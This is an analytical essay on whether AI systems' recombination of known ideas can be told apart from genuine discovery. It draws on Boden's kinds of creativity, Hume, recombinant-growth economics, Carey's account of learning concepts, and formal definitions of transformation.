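# Whether recombining known ideas can be told apart from genuine novel discovery

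## What skeptics mean by recombination and by discovery

The dispute over recombination is about whether artificial intelligence can make genuine discoveries or only rearrange what people already know. It centres on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Skeptics say that such a model only reshuffles its training data, so people supplied all the parts of any result, however surprising it looks. Their opponents answer that people do the same, because every discovery is a combination of things already known. This view is called the recombination thesis, and even some skeptics take it seriously. Budd and Scarfe (2026) think current AI lacks creative power, but in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* they ask whether all creation, from Shakespeare to Newton, isn't derivative too.

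The dispute sharpened in 2026, when AI systems settled a string of famous open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the result amazing. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, added that as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue instead that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs give none. Their objection doesn't settle whether the proofs are novel, because a wholly original proof could still baffle everyone.

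Developers train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then usually tune it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that meet some standard such as correctness. Many skeptics conclude directly from this training that models can only recombine known ideas. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that an AI agent picks its next action by predicting the most likely continuation of its prompt, so it follows the existing rules of a domain and cannot break them. They allow one exception, for tuning that pushes a model away from the human text it learned from. This exception looks large, because rewarding a model for correct proofs does not reward it for resembling human proofs, and by their own account tuning for correctness is ordinary practice. How models are trained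 therefore doesn't settle whether they can make genuine discoveries, and skeptics still have to say what exactly is missing.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Several skeptics borrow their definitions from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* defines creativity as the ability to come up with new, surprising and valuable ideas, and distinguishes three ways it happens.

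Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a field's current rules and assumptions allow. She compares it to a driver turning off the motorway and finding a pretty village she didn't know existed, though it was on her road map all along. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas it excluded become possible.

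*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) illustrates transformation with the chemist Friedrich Kekulé's work on the structure of benzene. If all organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Kekulé replaced the constraint "string" (an open curve) with "ring" (a closed curve). That one change made room for the whole of aromatic chemistry, which chemists explored for many years.

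Boden did not treat the first two kinds as second-rate. She thought that the vast majority of what original scientists and artists do is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that rare moments of transformation had opened up. The description "it only explores" therefore also fits most good scientists most of the time.

Boden also saw machines differently from the skeptics who now use her terms. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer. Any program can produce new pairings of old ideas, but picking the worthwhile ones takes a huge store of knowledge about the world, which no program had then. Language models, which learn from most of the text on the web, have changed that, and skeptics now tend to grant them combination but deny them transformation. Boden granted transformation to a few programs of her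 day. Evolutionary programs make random changes to their own rules and breed from the best results. She called the transforming part relatively easy and thought the hard part was stating the values that pick out a good result.

Franceschelli and Musolesi use Boden's categories to argue that language-model agents combine and explore but do not transform. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* reaches a milder version of the same conclusion, that current models struggle to revise the formulation of a problem. In both cases, transformation must mean more than it does in Boden's minimal sense, which a random tweak to a rule would satisfy. It must mean a deep change of rules that also turns out to be worth making, which is much harder to define.

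Boden also separated two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically new if nobody has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but Boden still counts the girl's remark as truly imaginative. Boden would hesitate only if an adult had been coaxing the girl towards figures of speech or had mentioned one of the key ideas.

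The distinction matters more for language models than for children. We can seldom credit a model that has read nearly everything the way we credit the girl, because an old idea is new to the model only if it was missing from the training text. Also, when a mathematician steers a model for months, as Alpöge did, some of the ideas may have come from the prompts.

### Three skeptical positions

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, has his own three-level scale, which the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023) reports from a talk in Toronto. The lowest level is interpolation, as when a system averages a million photographs of cats to produce a new cat. The next is extrapolation. His example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee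 Sedol in 2016 and which no one was known to have played before. The highest is invention, which would mean inventing Go rather than mastering it. Hassabis said AI had reached the first two levels but not the third.

He has kept the ladder since. At Stanford in 2026, as McDowell (2026) records, he called AlphaGo's strategies a novel idea and said there were more levels of creativity beyond that. True creativity, in the account of Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, would mean formulating a genuinely new concept that does not just extrapolate from what humans know. And in conversation with James Manyika, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis said that posing a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem. (He has also proposed a test, which is to train a model on nothing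 later than 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity; at the IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) he said that current systems could not do it.)

Hassabis concedes that AI does more than rearrange its training data, since he described Move 37 as outside what the system had seen. He also thinks the gap is temporary. He told Manyika that intuition is not magic and that an AI system could, in the limit, model it.

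However, the ladder is flawed because it changes scale near the top. Interpolation and extrapolation describe how far an output lies from the examples, while invention, going by his illustrations, describes what kind of thing the output is, such as a game rather than a move or a question rather than an answer. The kind of output doesn't determine its distance from the examples. A new question may be a small variation on a hundred old ones, and the answer to an old question may lie further from anything known than the question ever did. His examples also set a very high standard of quality. He wants a game "as elegant as Go", which almost no one has ever invented. Boden passes on a warning from the AI pioneer Seymour Papert about the "superhuman human fallacy" of saying that AI has failed because it cannot match achievements that are beyond most people.

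Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a different complaint in 2025, that AI training produces "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". *The Einstein AI model* was his response to a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would compress a century of science into five to ten years. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who could not question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are repeating his education, with benchmarks that pose very hard questions with known answers. He contrasts this with Copernicus, who went against all the knowledge of his time, or in machine-learning terms his entire training set, when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun.

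Wolf does not count Move 37 as a paradigm shift, because it was a straight-A answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. He expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', and said in advance that this would not be a paradigm shift either. So the proofs of 2026 don't refute his main claim, although his remark that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now out of date.

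For Wolf, an Einstein-level result in mathematics might be finding connections between unrelated fields and so proposing a new area of research. This is the most straightforward kind of combination in Boden's sense. Wolf objects to deference and does not seem much bothered by recombination itself. But dissent alone is not enough for discovery, because a model that rejected textbook claims at random would constantly challenge its training data and discover nothing. This is Boden's point about values again.

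The last position is that AI produces new outputs but no new methods. Marcus's remark about the Riemann proof is a modest version, since it covers one result and he could withdraw it if someone found a new technique in the proof. The engineer Georgios Mappouras generalises it in *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs*, published by Mind Matters, the news site of a centre that promotes human exceptionalism. He calls a result that humans had not encountered before "output novelty" and a new way of solving problems "algorithmic novelty". A chess engine finds moves that astonish grandmasters, he argues, but people had the idea of combining tree search with pruning, and the engine only runs it. His examples of algorithmic novelty include the fast Fourier transform and public-key cryptography.

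The distinction is clear for a chess engine, which outputs moves, but less clear for a system that can write an algorithm, because its output is then a method. Mappouras seems to accept that inventing an algorithm could count as discovery, since he says AI falls short "until" it invents fundamentally new ones. But his reason is that humans designed the architecture and training process, and therefore the space the system searches. That would still be true if a model invented an algorithm comparable to the fast Fourier transform. The same reasoning would also rule out discovery by human mathematicians, who did not design their own brains.

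A related argument places the source of novelty outside any single mind. Della Corte (2026), in *All the math we will not see*, imagines Babylon in 600 BC with modern AI hardware and only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics to train on. He doubts that anyone would expect the resulting system to reach Archimedes' theorems on floating paraboloids. In his account, mathematics depends on practical needs, shifting tastes and social negotiation, and does not extrapolate from its earlier state. This may well be right, but it is an intuition about an experiment nobody has run, and it also applies to people, since no lone Babylonian would have reached those theorems either.

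### What a usable line would have to do

A novelty criterion is a rule for deciding whether a result is a genuine discovery or only a recombination. Skeptics variously look for a new concept, dissent from received knowledge, a new method, or a change in the rules of a space. A criterion must meet four requirements to settle the dispute, and a fifth to be used for safety.

The line between recombination and novel discovery must leave real discoveries on both sides. If every scientific discovery counts as recombination, then "it only recombines" is no criticism of a machine. A criterion for novelty can just as easily accept too much. Boden points out that any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before, so a criterion that accepted every change would count an amateur painter's slight variation on the style she learned as novel. Boden prefers to count such tweaks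 as exploration.

A discovery should also get the same verdict under any equally accurate description. Kekulé's ring does not. It breaks a rule if we start from the chemists' rule that carbon forms strings, but it is a new combination of familiar things if the building blocks, meaning the items that count as already known, are carbon atoms and closed curves. Wolf's favourite modern example has the same problem. He calls it a paradigm shift when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes, but one could equally say that they joined a known mechanism to a known goal. Boden responded to a general form of this objection, which she credits to Wiggins, that transformation is only exploration one level up. She replied that exploration leaves the initial rules alone and transformation alters some of them. Her reply works when everyone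 agrees on what the initial rules were.

Independent judges must agree on how to apply the distinction. Boden admits that there is no clear-cut distinction between exploration and transformation, and that someone has to judge, case by case, whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Mappouras disagrees with Robert J. Marks, a fellow contributor to Mind Matters, who had classed recent AI mathematics as "horizontal" innovation, the kind that joins existing methods in a way nobody had appreciated. Mappouras accepts Marks's definitions but finds no innovation in the same results. Because they disagree about how to apply definitions they share, sharper definitions may not settle the dispute.

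A line between recombination and discovery must be usable before anyone knows what an idea will lead to. Historians can wait, and often they have to. Colleagues reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. Wolf says that paradigm shifts usually win Nobel prizes once their impact is clear, which makes the prize a poor guide to what a model will do next month. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem, partly because designing the test would take transformational creativity. They expect that people will recognise the purest form only when agents start to show it, for instance by deriving a new non-Euclidean geometry.

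Finally, the line between recombination and discovery is useful for safety only if it tracks harm. An AI developer's safety policy may set a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A novelty criterion could mark that threshold only if discoveries were more dangerous than recombinations, or at least gave better warning of danger. The skeptics' definitions don't guarantee this. A new geometry would meet the strictest standard that any of them sets and would probably hurt nobody, while a weapon assembled from published steps would meet none of their standards.

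## The argument that all discovery is recombination

The recombination thesis is much older than the dispute about AI. The classic version is in David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argued that the mind's creative power, though it seems unlimited, amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience supply. In his account, we imagine a golden mountain by combining the ideas of gold and mountain, and we form the idea of God by taking the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds and increasing them without limit.

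Hume gave two reasons for thinking that all our ideas come from earlier sensations or feelings. First, when we analyse an idea, we always find that it breaks down into simple ideas copied from them. Second, people who lack a sense lack its ideas, so a blind man has no notion of colour until he gains his sight. Hume challenges opponents to produce an idea they think has no such origin, and accepts the job of finding one. He was unlikely to fail, because an operation like "increase without limit" can produce an idea very different from its source, and someone who may choose both the materials and the operations can find an origin for almost any idea.

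Hume himself gave a counterexample. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. If he sees the other shades arranged from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap, and Hume thought he could fill it from his own imagination. Hume held that each shade is a distinct simple idea, so the man has not assembled the missing one from parts. Hume dismissed the case as too unusual to change his general rule. Filling a gap between known examples is interpolation, the lowest level in Hassabis's ranking, so the one exception Hume admitted is the kind of new idea that today's skeptics find least creative.

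Hume's thesis is also about what people can think, and he had a quite different view of how they find out what is true. Later in the *Enquiry* he argues that Adam, even with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have worked out from water's clearness and fluidity that it can suffocate people. He also says that nobody could have discovered by argument alone that gunpowder explodes. "Water can suffocate you" and "water cannot suffocate you" both combine familiar ideas, and somebody had to find out which was true. Hume is therefore a poor authority for the claim that all discovery is recombination, at least for discoveries about physical causes.

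### Combinations that change the framework

Economists later made combination the source of growth. In Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in English in 1934, entrepreneurs carry out "new combinations" of materials and forces, such as by introducing a new good, a new method of production or a new way to organise an industry. Schumpeter did not count changes made in small steps, such as a small shop's gradual growth into a great department store, and left these to the ordinary economics of adaptation. Building a railway was his example of a change that comes in a jump and alters the framework itself. He thus used "combination" for the greater achievement, the opposite of its meaning in today's dispute.

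The economist W. Brian Arthur works out the thesis in more detail for technology in *The structure of invention* (2007). He argues that every technology has a base principle, the idea of using some effect for a purpose. Radar's principle is to send out radio waves and analyse what distant objects reflect. Principles are "never invented from nothing", he says, because people always take them from something that already exists. Frank Whittle, one of the inventors of the jet engine, considered rockets, a turbine driving a propeller, and a fan driven by a piston engine, all borrowed from other uses. Then it occurred to him to replace the piston engine with a turbine.

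Arthur still separates invention from improvement. He defines an invention as a technology whose base principle is new to its purpose. The jet engine counts as an invention because earlier aircraft used pistons and propellers. James Watt's steam engine counts as an improvement because Watt added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine and kept the principle. Arthur admits that it is often debatable whether a principle is new to a purpose.

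Two leading proponents of combination still distinguished ordinary from radical novelty. This weakens the common reply to skeptics that all discovery is recombination. That reply answers the complaint that AI only recombines known ideas, but a skeptic can still argue that people sometimes make combinations that change the framework and AI does not.

### Choosing among combinations

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) turned the thesis into a mathematical model. Researchers in the model make new ideas by reconfiguring old ones, much as an agricultural station cross-pollinates plant varieties, and each success becomes available for further combination. Weitzman's example, which the economist Matt Clancy retells in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, is Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus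 before one worked.

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* ideas, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas give 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Suppose that a research community can test 5,000 pairs a year and that 1% of pairs are good. With 100 ideas, the community can test every pair within a year, so judgment about which to test hardly matters. With 1,000 ideas, testing every pair would take about a century. In the first year, researchers who pick at random would find about 50 of the 4,995 good pairs, whereas researchers with perfect judgment would find them all.

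The problem gets worse when successful combinations become ideas that can themselves be combined. Clancy also starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs work. The first round adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and these yield 61 more ideas. Growth looks steady for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, with 153 million untried pairs by the sixth. If each test cost a million dollars, the entire US GDP in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less our ability to generate new ideas than our ability to process them into usable form.

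Combinations of any size far outnumber pairs. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, which gives 2^*N* recipes. By Clancy's count, 266 ingredients give about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones recounts a story that when the economist Paul Romer presented such numbers at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". In Jones's model, the value of each recipe is a random draw, and research consists of finding out what the recipes are worth.

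Henri Poincaré thought the same about his own field. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he wrote that mathematical creation means choosing well among combinations of known entities, since anyone could make new ones. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* quotes him as saying, "Invention is discernment, choice." He added that the most fertile combinations often join distant fields, although most such combinations are sterile. A lifetime would be too short to inspect every combination, he argued, and the sterile ones never come to mind, as if an examiner saw only the candidates who had passed an earlier examination.

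Perhaps, then, the distinction should be between choosing combinations well and merely combining. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, reports general agreement among philosophers that an approach is not creative if it depends centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or the mechanical checking of every possibility. But this is a test of how someone searched, and it reveals little about what they found. Duede gives the example of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A computer can add the numbers one after another. Both methods give 5,050. Edison's search for a filament would count as largely uncreative under this test, although nobody doubts that he found something.

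The need to choose among combinations is also a weak basis for skepticism about AI. No computer could find a long proof by trying every combination of symbols, so a system that finds one must have some way of choosing well. Clancy describes an argument by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl that even a superintelligent AI would eventually face too many ideas to search their combinations efficiently. People would reach that limit much sooner.

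### New phenomena

Arthur himself found a gap in the thesis. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), he asked why, if everything is a combination of what existed before, nobody built a magnetic resonance scanner out of flint and obsidian. His answer is that people occasionally capture a newly discovered phenomenon, which gives them more building blocks. For example, physicists found that they could affect the spin of certain atomic nuclei and use this to make measurements, which they could not have learned by combining stone tools. In a talk reported by the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS, 2019), Arthur said that many technologies since the 1950s have used quantum phenomena in this way.

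He tried to close the gap in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, an essay from the same year as the flint example. He points out that people always capture phenomena with technologies they already have. Radar depends on the fact that metal reflects radio waves, but engineers needed existing transmitters, circuits and receivers to harness it, so "we are back at the same mechanism". This doesn't work, because the phenomenon people find with an apparatus is not a combination of old parts, even though the apparatus is. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, many laboratories had similar equipment, and nobody could have inferred the existence of the rays from a list of its components.

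Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call a discovery gap-revealing if it brings an unexpected phenomenon to light, and gap-bridging if it solves a problem that people had already specified. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a PhD student, noticed bursts in the chart of a new radio telescope that recurred at fixed intervals from a single patch of sky. She could not explain this "scruff", as she thought of it, which came from the first known pulsar. It is hard to say what ideas she had combined. Noticing a phenomenon is not always enough, though. Arthur points out that John Tyndall saw in 1876 that *Penicillium* mould inhibits bacteria, half a century before Alexander Fleming, but it was Fleming who clearly stated what the effect could be used for.

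Discoveries of new phenomena are an exception to the recombination thesis, but they don't distinguish people from machines very well. Neither a program nor an astronomer will find a new kind of star from old books alone, but engineers can connect a program to a telescope.

The exception is harder to apply in mathematics. Arthur allows phenomena that are not physical, including effects in logic. One of his examples, which underlies a technique in radio, is that combining two sine waves of different frequencies produces oscillations at the sum and the difference of those frequencies. To an engineer who had never thought of it, this was an effect to capture, but it also follows from old trigonometry. Whether it was a new building block or a rearrangement of old ones depends on whether we count everything that follows from what we know as already known.

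### What counts as a building block

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941) gives the extreme case. The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to the page and 80 characters to the line, in an alphabet of 25 symbols. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25 to the power 1,312,000 books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. The library includes every scientific theory that anyone will ever write in those symbols, in several volumes if necessary, along with every version with a mistake.

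If letters are the building blocks, every discovery is a recombination, but so is everything else anyone writes. The thesis is then true but uninformative, since we could know it without examining a single discovery. Owning a library of every possible book wouldn't help a scientist either. To ask for a particular book, a reader must give its address, and each book needs its own. If the addresses use the same 25 symbols as the books, about 96% of them have to be at least as long as the books themselves. Finding the right book therefore takes as much work as writing it, which is an extreme case of Weitzman's bottleneck.

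If the building blocks are instead whole theories, the system that the astronomer Tycho Brahe made in the 1580s is still a recombination. It combined two older systems by having the planets circle the sun, as Copernicus had proposed, while the sun circled the earth, as Ptolemy had held. Johannes Kepler's discovery, published in 1609, that Mars moves in an ellipse is not a recombination at this scale, because neither Copernicus's nor Ptolemy's system had elliptical orbits. If the blocks are concepts, Kepler's result is again a recombination, of a sun-centred system with a curve that Greek geometers had studied (and of Brahe's measurements, if we treat those as already known). A defender of the thesis who may choose the size of the blocks after seeing a discovery can therefore always call it a recombination, and a skeptic with the same freedom can always call it novel.

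Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak illustrate a further problem with small blocks in an experiment that Arthur describes in the 2009 essay. They had a computer randomly wire together copies of one component, a simple logic circuit called a NAND gate. Whenever a circuit performed one of the useful functions on a list they had supplied, it became a component for later attempts. After about a quarter of a million steps, the system had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler functions off the list, the complex circuits never appeared.

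Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NAND gates, so the adder could be expressed in the original blocks in both versions of the experiment, but the computer reached it in only one. Defenders of the recombination thesis usually show that a discovery could be expressed in old terms, but we want to know whether a scientist or an AI system could have reached it. Arthur and Polak also wrote the list of needs themselves, so the computer never had to decide which circuits were worth keeping, which Boden thought was the hard part.

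### Whether anyone can acquire a new building block

The most natural blocks are the concepts a person has at a given time. They are large enough to avoid the problem of the Library of Babel, where every possible book is a recombination of letters, and small enough that ordinary combinations of ideas count as recombination. The thesis would then be false if people could acquire a concept they could not express with their old ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn such a concept.

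Fodor argued that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about which things it applies to and testing it on examples. Suppose an experimenter teaches someone the made-up word "blick", which applies to anything green or square. The learner has to form the hypothesis that blicks are green or square. She can do this only if she can already think "green or square", so all she gains is a word. By the same reasoning, she could not learn a concept that she had no way to express beforehand, so Fodor accepted that any concept we cannot build from others must be innate. Critics asked how evolution could have given our ancestors the concept of a carburettor.

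The psychologist Susan Carey makes the strongest case on the other side, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Her main example is number. Infants can keep track of about three objects at once and roughly compare larger collections, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At about two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as something like a nursery rhyme. They work out what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three". Usually between the ages of three and four, they realise that each next word in the list goes with a collection that has one more thing in it, which gives them the meaning of all the number words they can recite. In this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, children first know most of the words only by their order, and use that order to reach a meaning they could not have stated beforehand.

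Carey thinks that scientists do the same. She and the psychologist Marianne Wiser studied a group of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who had a single notion for what we now call heat (how much of it a body holds) and temperature (how hot the body is). They could not have defined temperature by adding a condition to that notion, because the notion itself confused the two. The chemist Joseph Black drew the distinction clearly in the eighteenth century. Carey considers this a new building block and thinks that calling it a combination of old ones gets the history wrong.

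Fodor's side replies that a child who notices that the next word means "one more" must already be able to think "one more". Lance Rips and two fellow psychologists added in 2006 that the child's evidence fits other systems just as well, including one in which the numbers start again after a while, like the hours on a clock. A child who concludes that the numbers carry on must therefore have brought something to the task. Carey can grant much of this. The child may well start with a way to notice that one small collection has one more member than another. But the child can't yet represent exactly seven, and gains that ability from the structure of a list that other people taught her.

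Carey's argument seems stronger than Fodor's. Fodor's depends on the premise that testing hypotheses is the only way to learn a concept, and he later allowed that people may acquire concepts by some process that isn't learning in this sense. Still, a defender of the recombination thesis can describe bootstrapping as a combination of a memorised list, an ability to compare small collections and an analogy between the two. Like Hume, such a defender is free to choose which operations count as combining. For formal languages, at least, logicians can define exactly what "expressible in old terms" means.

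Neither view by itself implies that people can acquire new concepts and AI cannot. If Fodor is right, neither people nor machines can learn a truly new concept. If Carey is right, minds can get new concepts by learning how symbols relate to one another before they know what the symbols mean, which is roughly how a language model starts learning words.

### Vague lines

A skeptic may reply that our inability to say exactly where recombination stops does not show that nothing lies beyond it. "Bald" has no precise boundary either. Losing a single hair never turns a man from not bald to bald, yet some men are bald and others are not. Hume similarly observed that we can pass from one colour to its most remote opposite by steps too small to notice, even though the two colours differ.

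This reply correctly rebuts one bad argument. Boden concedes that there is no clear-cut distinction between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it, without conceding that they are the same.

The main problem with the word "recombination", more than its vagueness, is that it depends on what counts as a building block. Kepler's ellipse is clearly a recombination if the blocks are concepts and clearly not one if they are whole theories. In this respect "recombination" is more like "tall" than "bald". A tall jockey may be a short basketball player, so whether he is tall has no answer until someone names the comparison group, and after that only ordinary vagueness is left. Likewise, the claim that AI only recombines is incomplete until the skeptic names the knowledge base, the building blocks and the permitted ways of joining them, and the skeptic has to do so before looking at the result.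 Some cases will still be borderline, but the skeptic can accept that.

People can also agree that one man is balder than another without agreeing on where baldness starts. It is much less clear whether Röntgen's discovery of X-rays was more novel than Whittle's jet engine. Röntgen found a new phenomenon with familiar equipment, while Whittle applied a borrowed principle to a new purpose. Ranking them requires first deciding which kind of novelty counts for more, and pointing out that "bald" is vague doesn't help with that.

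Finally, a vague word can be applied with confidence only in clear cases. Chicken ice cream can be classified without a test. People argue about results such as a proof that combines known methods in a way no one had tried, and if these are borderline cases, the skeptic's reply doesn't tell us how to classify them. Lawmakers can set a cut-off for a vague word, such as eighteen for "adult", because everyone agrees on how to count years. A cut-off for novelty would also need something to count.

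## Formal definitions of novelty

Researchers in computational creativity, who build and study programs for creative work, have tried to define Boden's categories precisely enough to use them for counting. Logicians and machine-learning researchers have other definitions, which start from a vocabulary or from a model's training data.

### Transformation as search

Geraint Wiggins (2006) put Boden's scheme into symbols in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. He starts with a universe, *U*, that contains every possible idea, including half-finished ones. A set of rules, *R*, picks out the ideas that make up a field's conceptual space. A second set, *T*, is a search method that uses the ideas someone has reached so far to produce the ones to consider next. A third set, *E*, scores ideas for value.

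Boden did not distinguish *R* from *T*. Wiggins separates them because people who follow the same rules can work very differently. An expert organist can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginning student struggles. Both follow the same rules of harmony but differ in technique.

Once *R* and *T* are separate, an idea can obey every rule of a field and still be out of reach of a particular person's method. She can therefore arrive at a difficult new idea in three ways. She can search for a long time with her existing method, change her method, or change the rules to allow the idea. Wiggins notes that an outsider often couldn't tell these apart. The route also doesn't determine how important the idea is. A change of rules might admit only one more idea, and a dull one, while ordinary exploration might find something that nobody else's method would have reached.

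He then shows that transformational creativity, which changes the rules, is exploratory creativity one level up, because it searches through possible sets of rules. People write rules in some language, so every possible set of rules is a string of symbols, and these strings form a universe that can be searched in the same way as ideas. Some rules define which strings are proper sets of rules, a search method moves from one set to another, and a scoring method ranks them. At a minimum, a new set of rules is worth having if it admits an idea that the old scoring method already rates as valuable. Kekulé's ring fits this well, because chemists judged it by whether it explained the chemical data, which didn't depend on whether they believed in chains or rings.

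Boden replied that this doesn't abolish the distinction, but it does mean that transformation needs no special mental process that search lacks. A machine that can search can also transform a space, provided its rules are in a form it can edit. Wiggins doesn't pursue what happens if we apply the same step again, to the rules for changing rules.

Wiggins's framework also weakens Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that a system trained to predict text must stay inside the existing rules. A search method can produce ideas that break *R*. Wiggins calls this "aberration" and suggests revising the rules to include any such ideas that turn out to be valuable. A language model makes many statements that break the rules of a field. Most are mistakes, and it is an open question how often one is worth keeping.

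Wiggins adds a condition that might help a skeptic. He thinks a creator can transform a space only if it is in some sense aware of its own rules, because otherwise it couldn't search among alternatives. A happy accident would be a separate category. If awareness means being able to state the rules and propose changes to them, current language models easily meet the condition. If it means something closer to self-consciousness, we couldn't tell from a discovery whether its creator met the condition.

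Some researchers think transformation still deserves separate study. Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* that exploratory creativity mostly corresponds to search and optimisation algorithms that computer scientists already understand well. They say transformation may be a better source of new algorithms because it works one level above exploration.

### What counts as a change of rules

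The upper level of Wiggins's framework can identify which rulebooks are acceptable, valuable or reachable, but Wiggins never defined when one system is a transformation of another. In the 2012 conference paper *A closer look at creativity as search*, the computer scientist Graeme Ritchie defines system B as a transformation of system A if an upper-level search starting from A can reach B, and if A and B accept different items.

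Ritchie scores acceptability between 0 and 1, because whether a text is a story can be a matter of degree. His definition of transformation is therefore satisfied if a single text's score moves from 0.70 to 0.71. He acknowledges that a difference in one item is enough, and says that people who think of transformation as radical might want to strengthen the definition. Boden had the same problem with the amateur painter who slightly varies her style.

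Measuring how much depends on a changed rule can strengthen a definition of novelty as rule change. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) represents a science as a network of constraints, with an arrow from each constraint to whatever it presupposes. In geometry, the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees has an arrow to the parallel postulate, which says that through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel line. Constraints with no outgoing arrows are the axioms. The "transformative potential" of a constraint is the number of other constraints that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The paper proves that the constraint with the most potential is always an axiom, which matches Thomas Kuhn's view that scientific revolutions change a field's foundations.

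The constraint with the most dependants must be an axiom. If it were not, it would presuppose some other constraint. Everything that depends on the first constraint would also depend on the second, and so would the first itself. The second would then have at least one more dependant than the first, which contradicts the assumption that the first has the most.

The proof is valid, but it uses only the fact that dependence passes along chains and never goes in a circle. By the same argument, the brick that holds up the most other bricks in a stack must stand on the ground. Schapiro and his co-authors define an axiom as something that depends on nothing, and potential as a count of dependants, so the theorem follows from their definitions and isn't a discovery about science. It doesn't show that scientists who change axioms make greater discoveries, or even that every axiom has more potential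 than every rule. If one axiom supports a single rule, and another supports a rule on which five more rules rest, the second axiom's rule has five dependants and the first axiom has only one.

The network also depends on which statements its author chooses as axioms. Given the other usual axioms of geometry, the parallel postulate and the 180-degree rule imply each other, so a textbook writer could make the 180-degree rule the axiom and prove the postulate from it. This would change the potential of both, although the geometry would be the same. The measure therefore fails a basic requirement for a novelty criterion, that equally accurate descriptions should get the same verdict.

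Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, look at the learner instead of the rules. In their example, a customer in a record shop explains a genre called "grey music" by naming one song after another, while the assistant keeps revising his idea of the genre. They define a learner as any function that takes a sequence of examples and returns a hypothesis, which is a program that recognises members of the genre. An item is novel if it is not among the examples so far, and transformative if adding it to the sequence changes the learner's hypothesis.

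They prove that neither novelty nor transformation implies the other. An assistant who always gives the same answer will hear many novel songs and never change it. An assistant whose answer depends only on how many songs he has heard will change it even when the customer repeats a song. If the assistant ignores the order and repetition of songs, transformation requires novelty, because a repeated song gives him no new information.

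These definitions are exact, but they concern what a learner takes in. A physics student who changes her mind after reading Einstein has undergone a transformation in this sense, although she has discovered nothing. The new hypothesis may also be worse than the old one, because the definition does not require it to be true.

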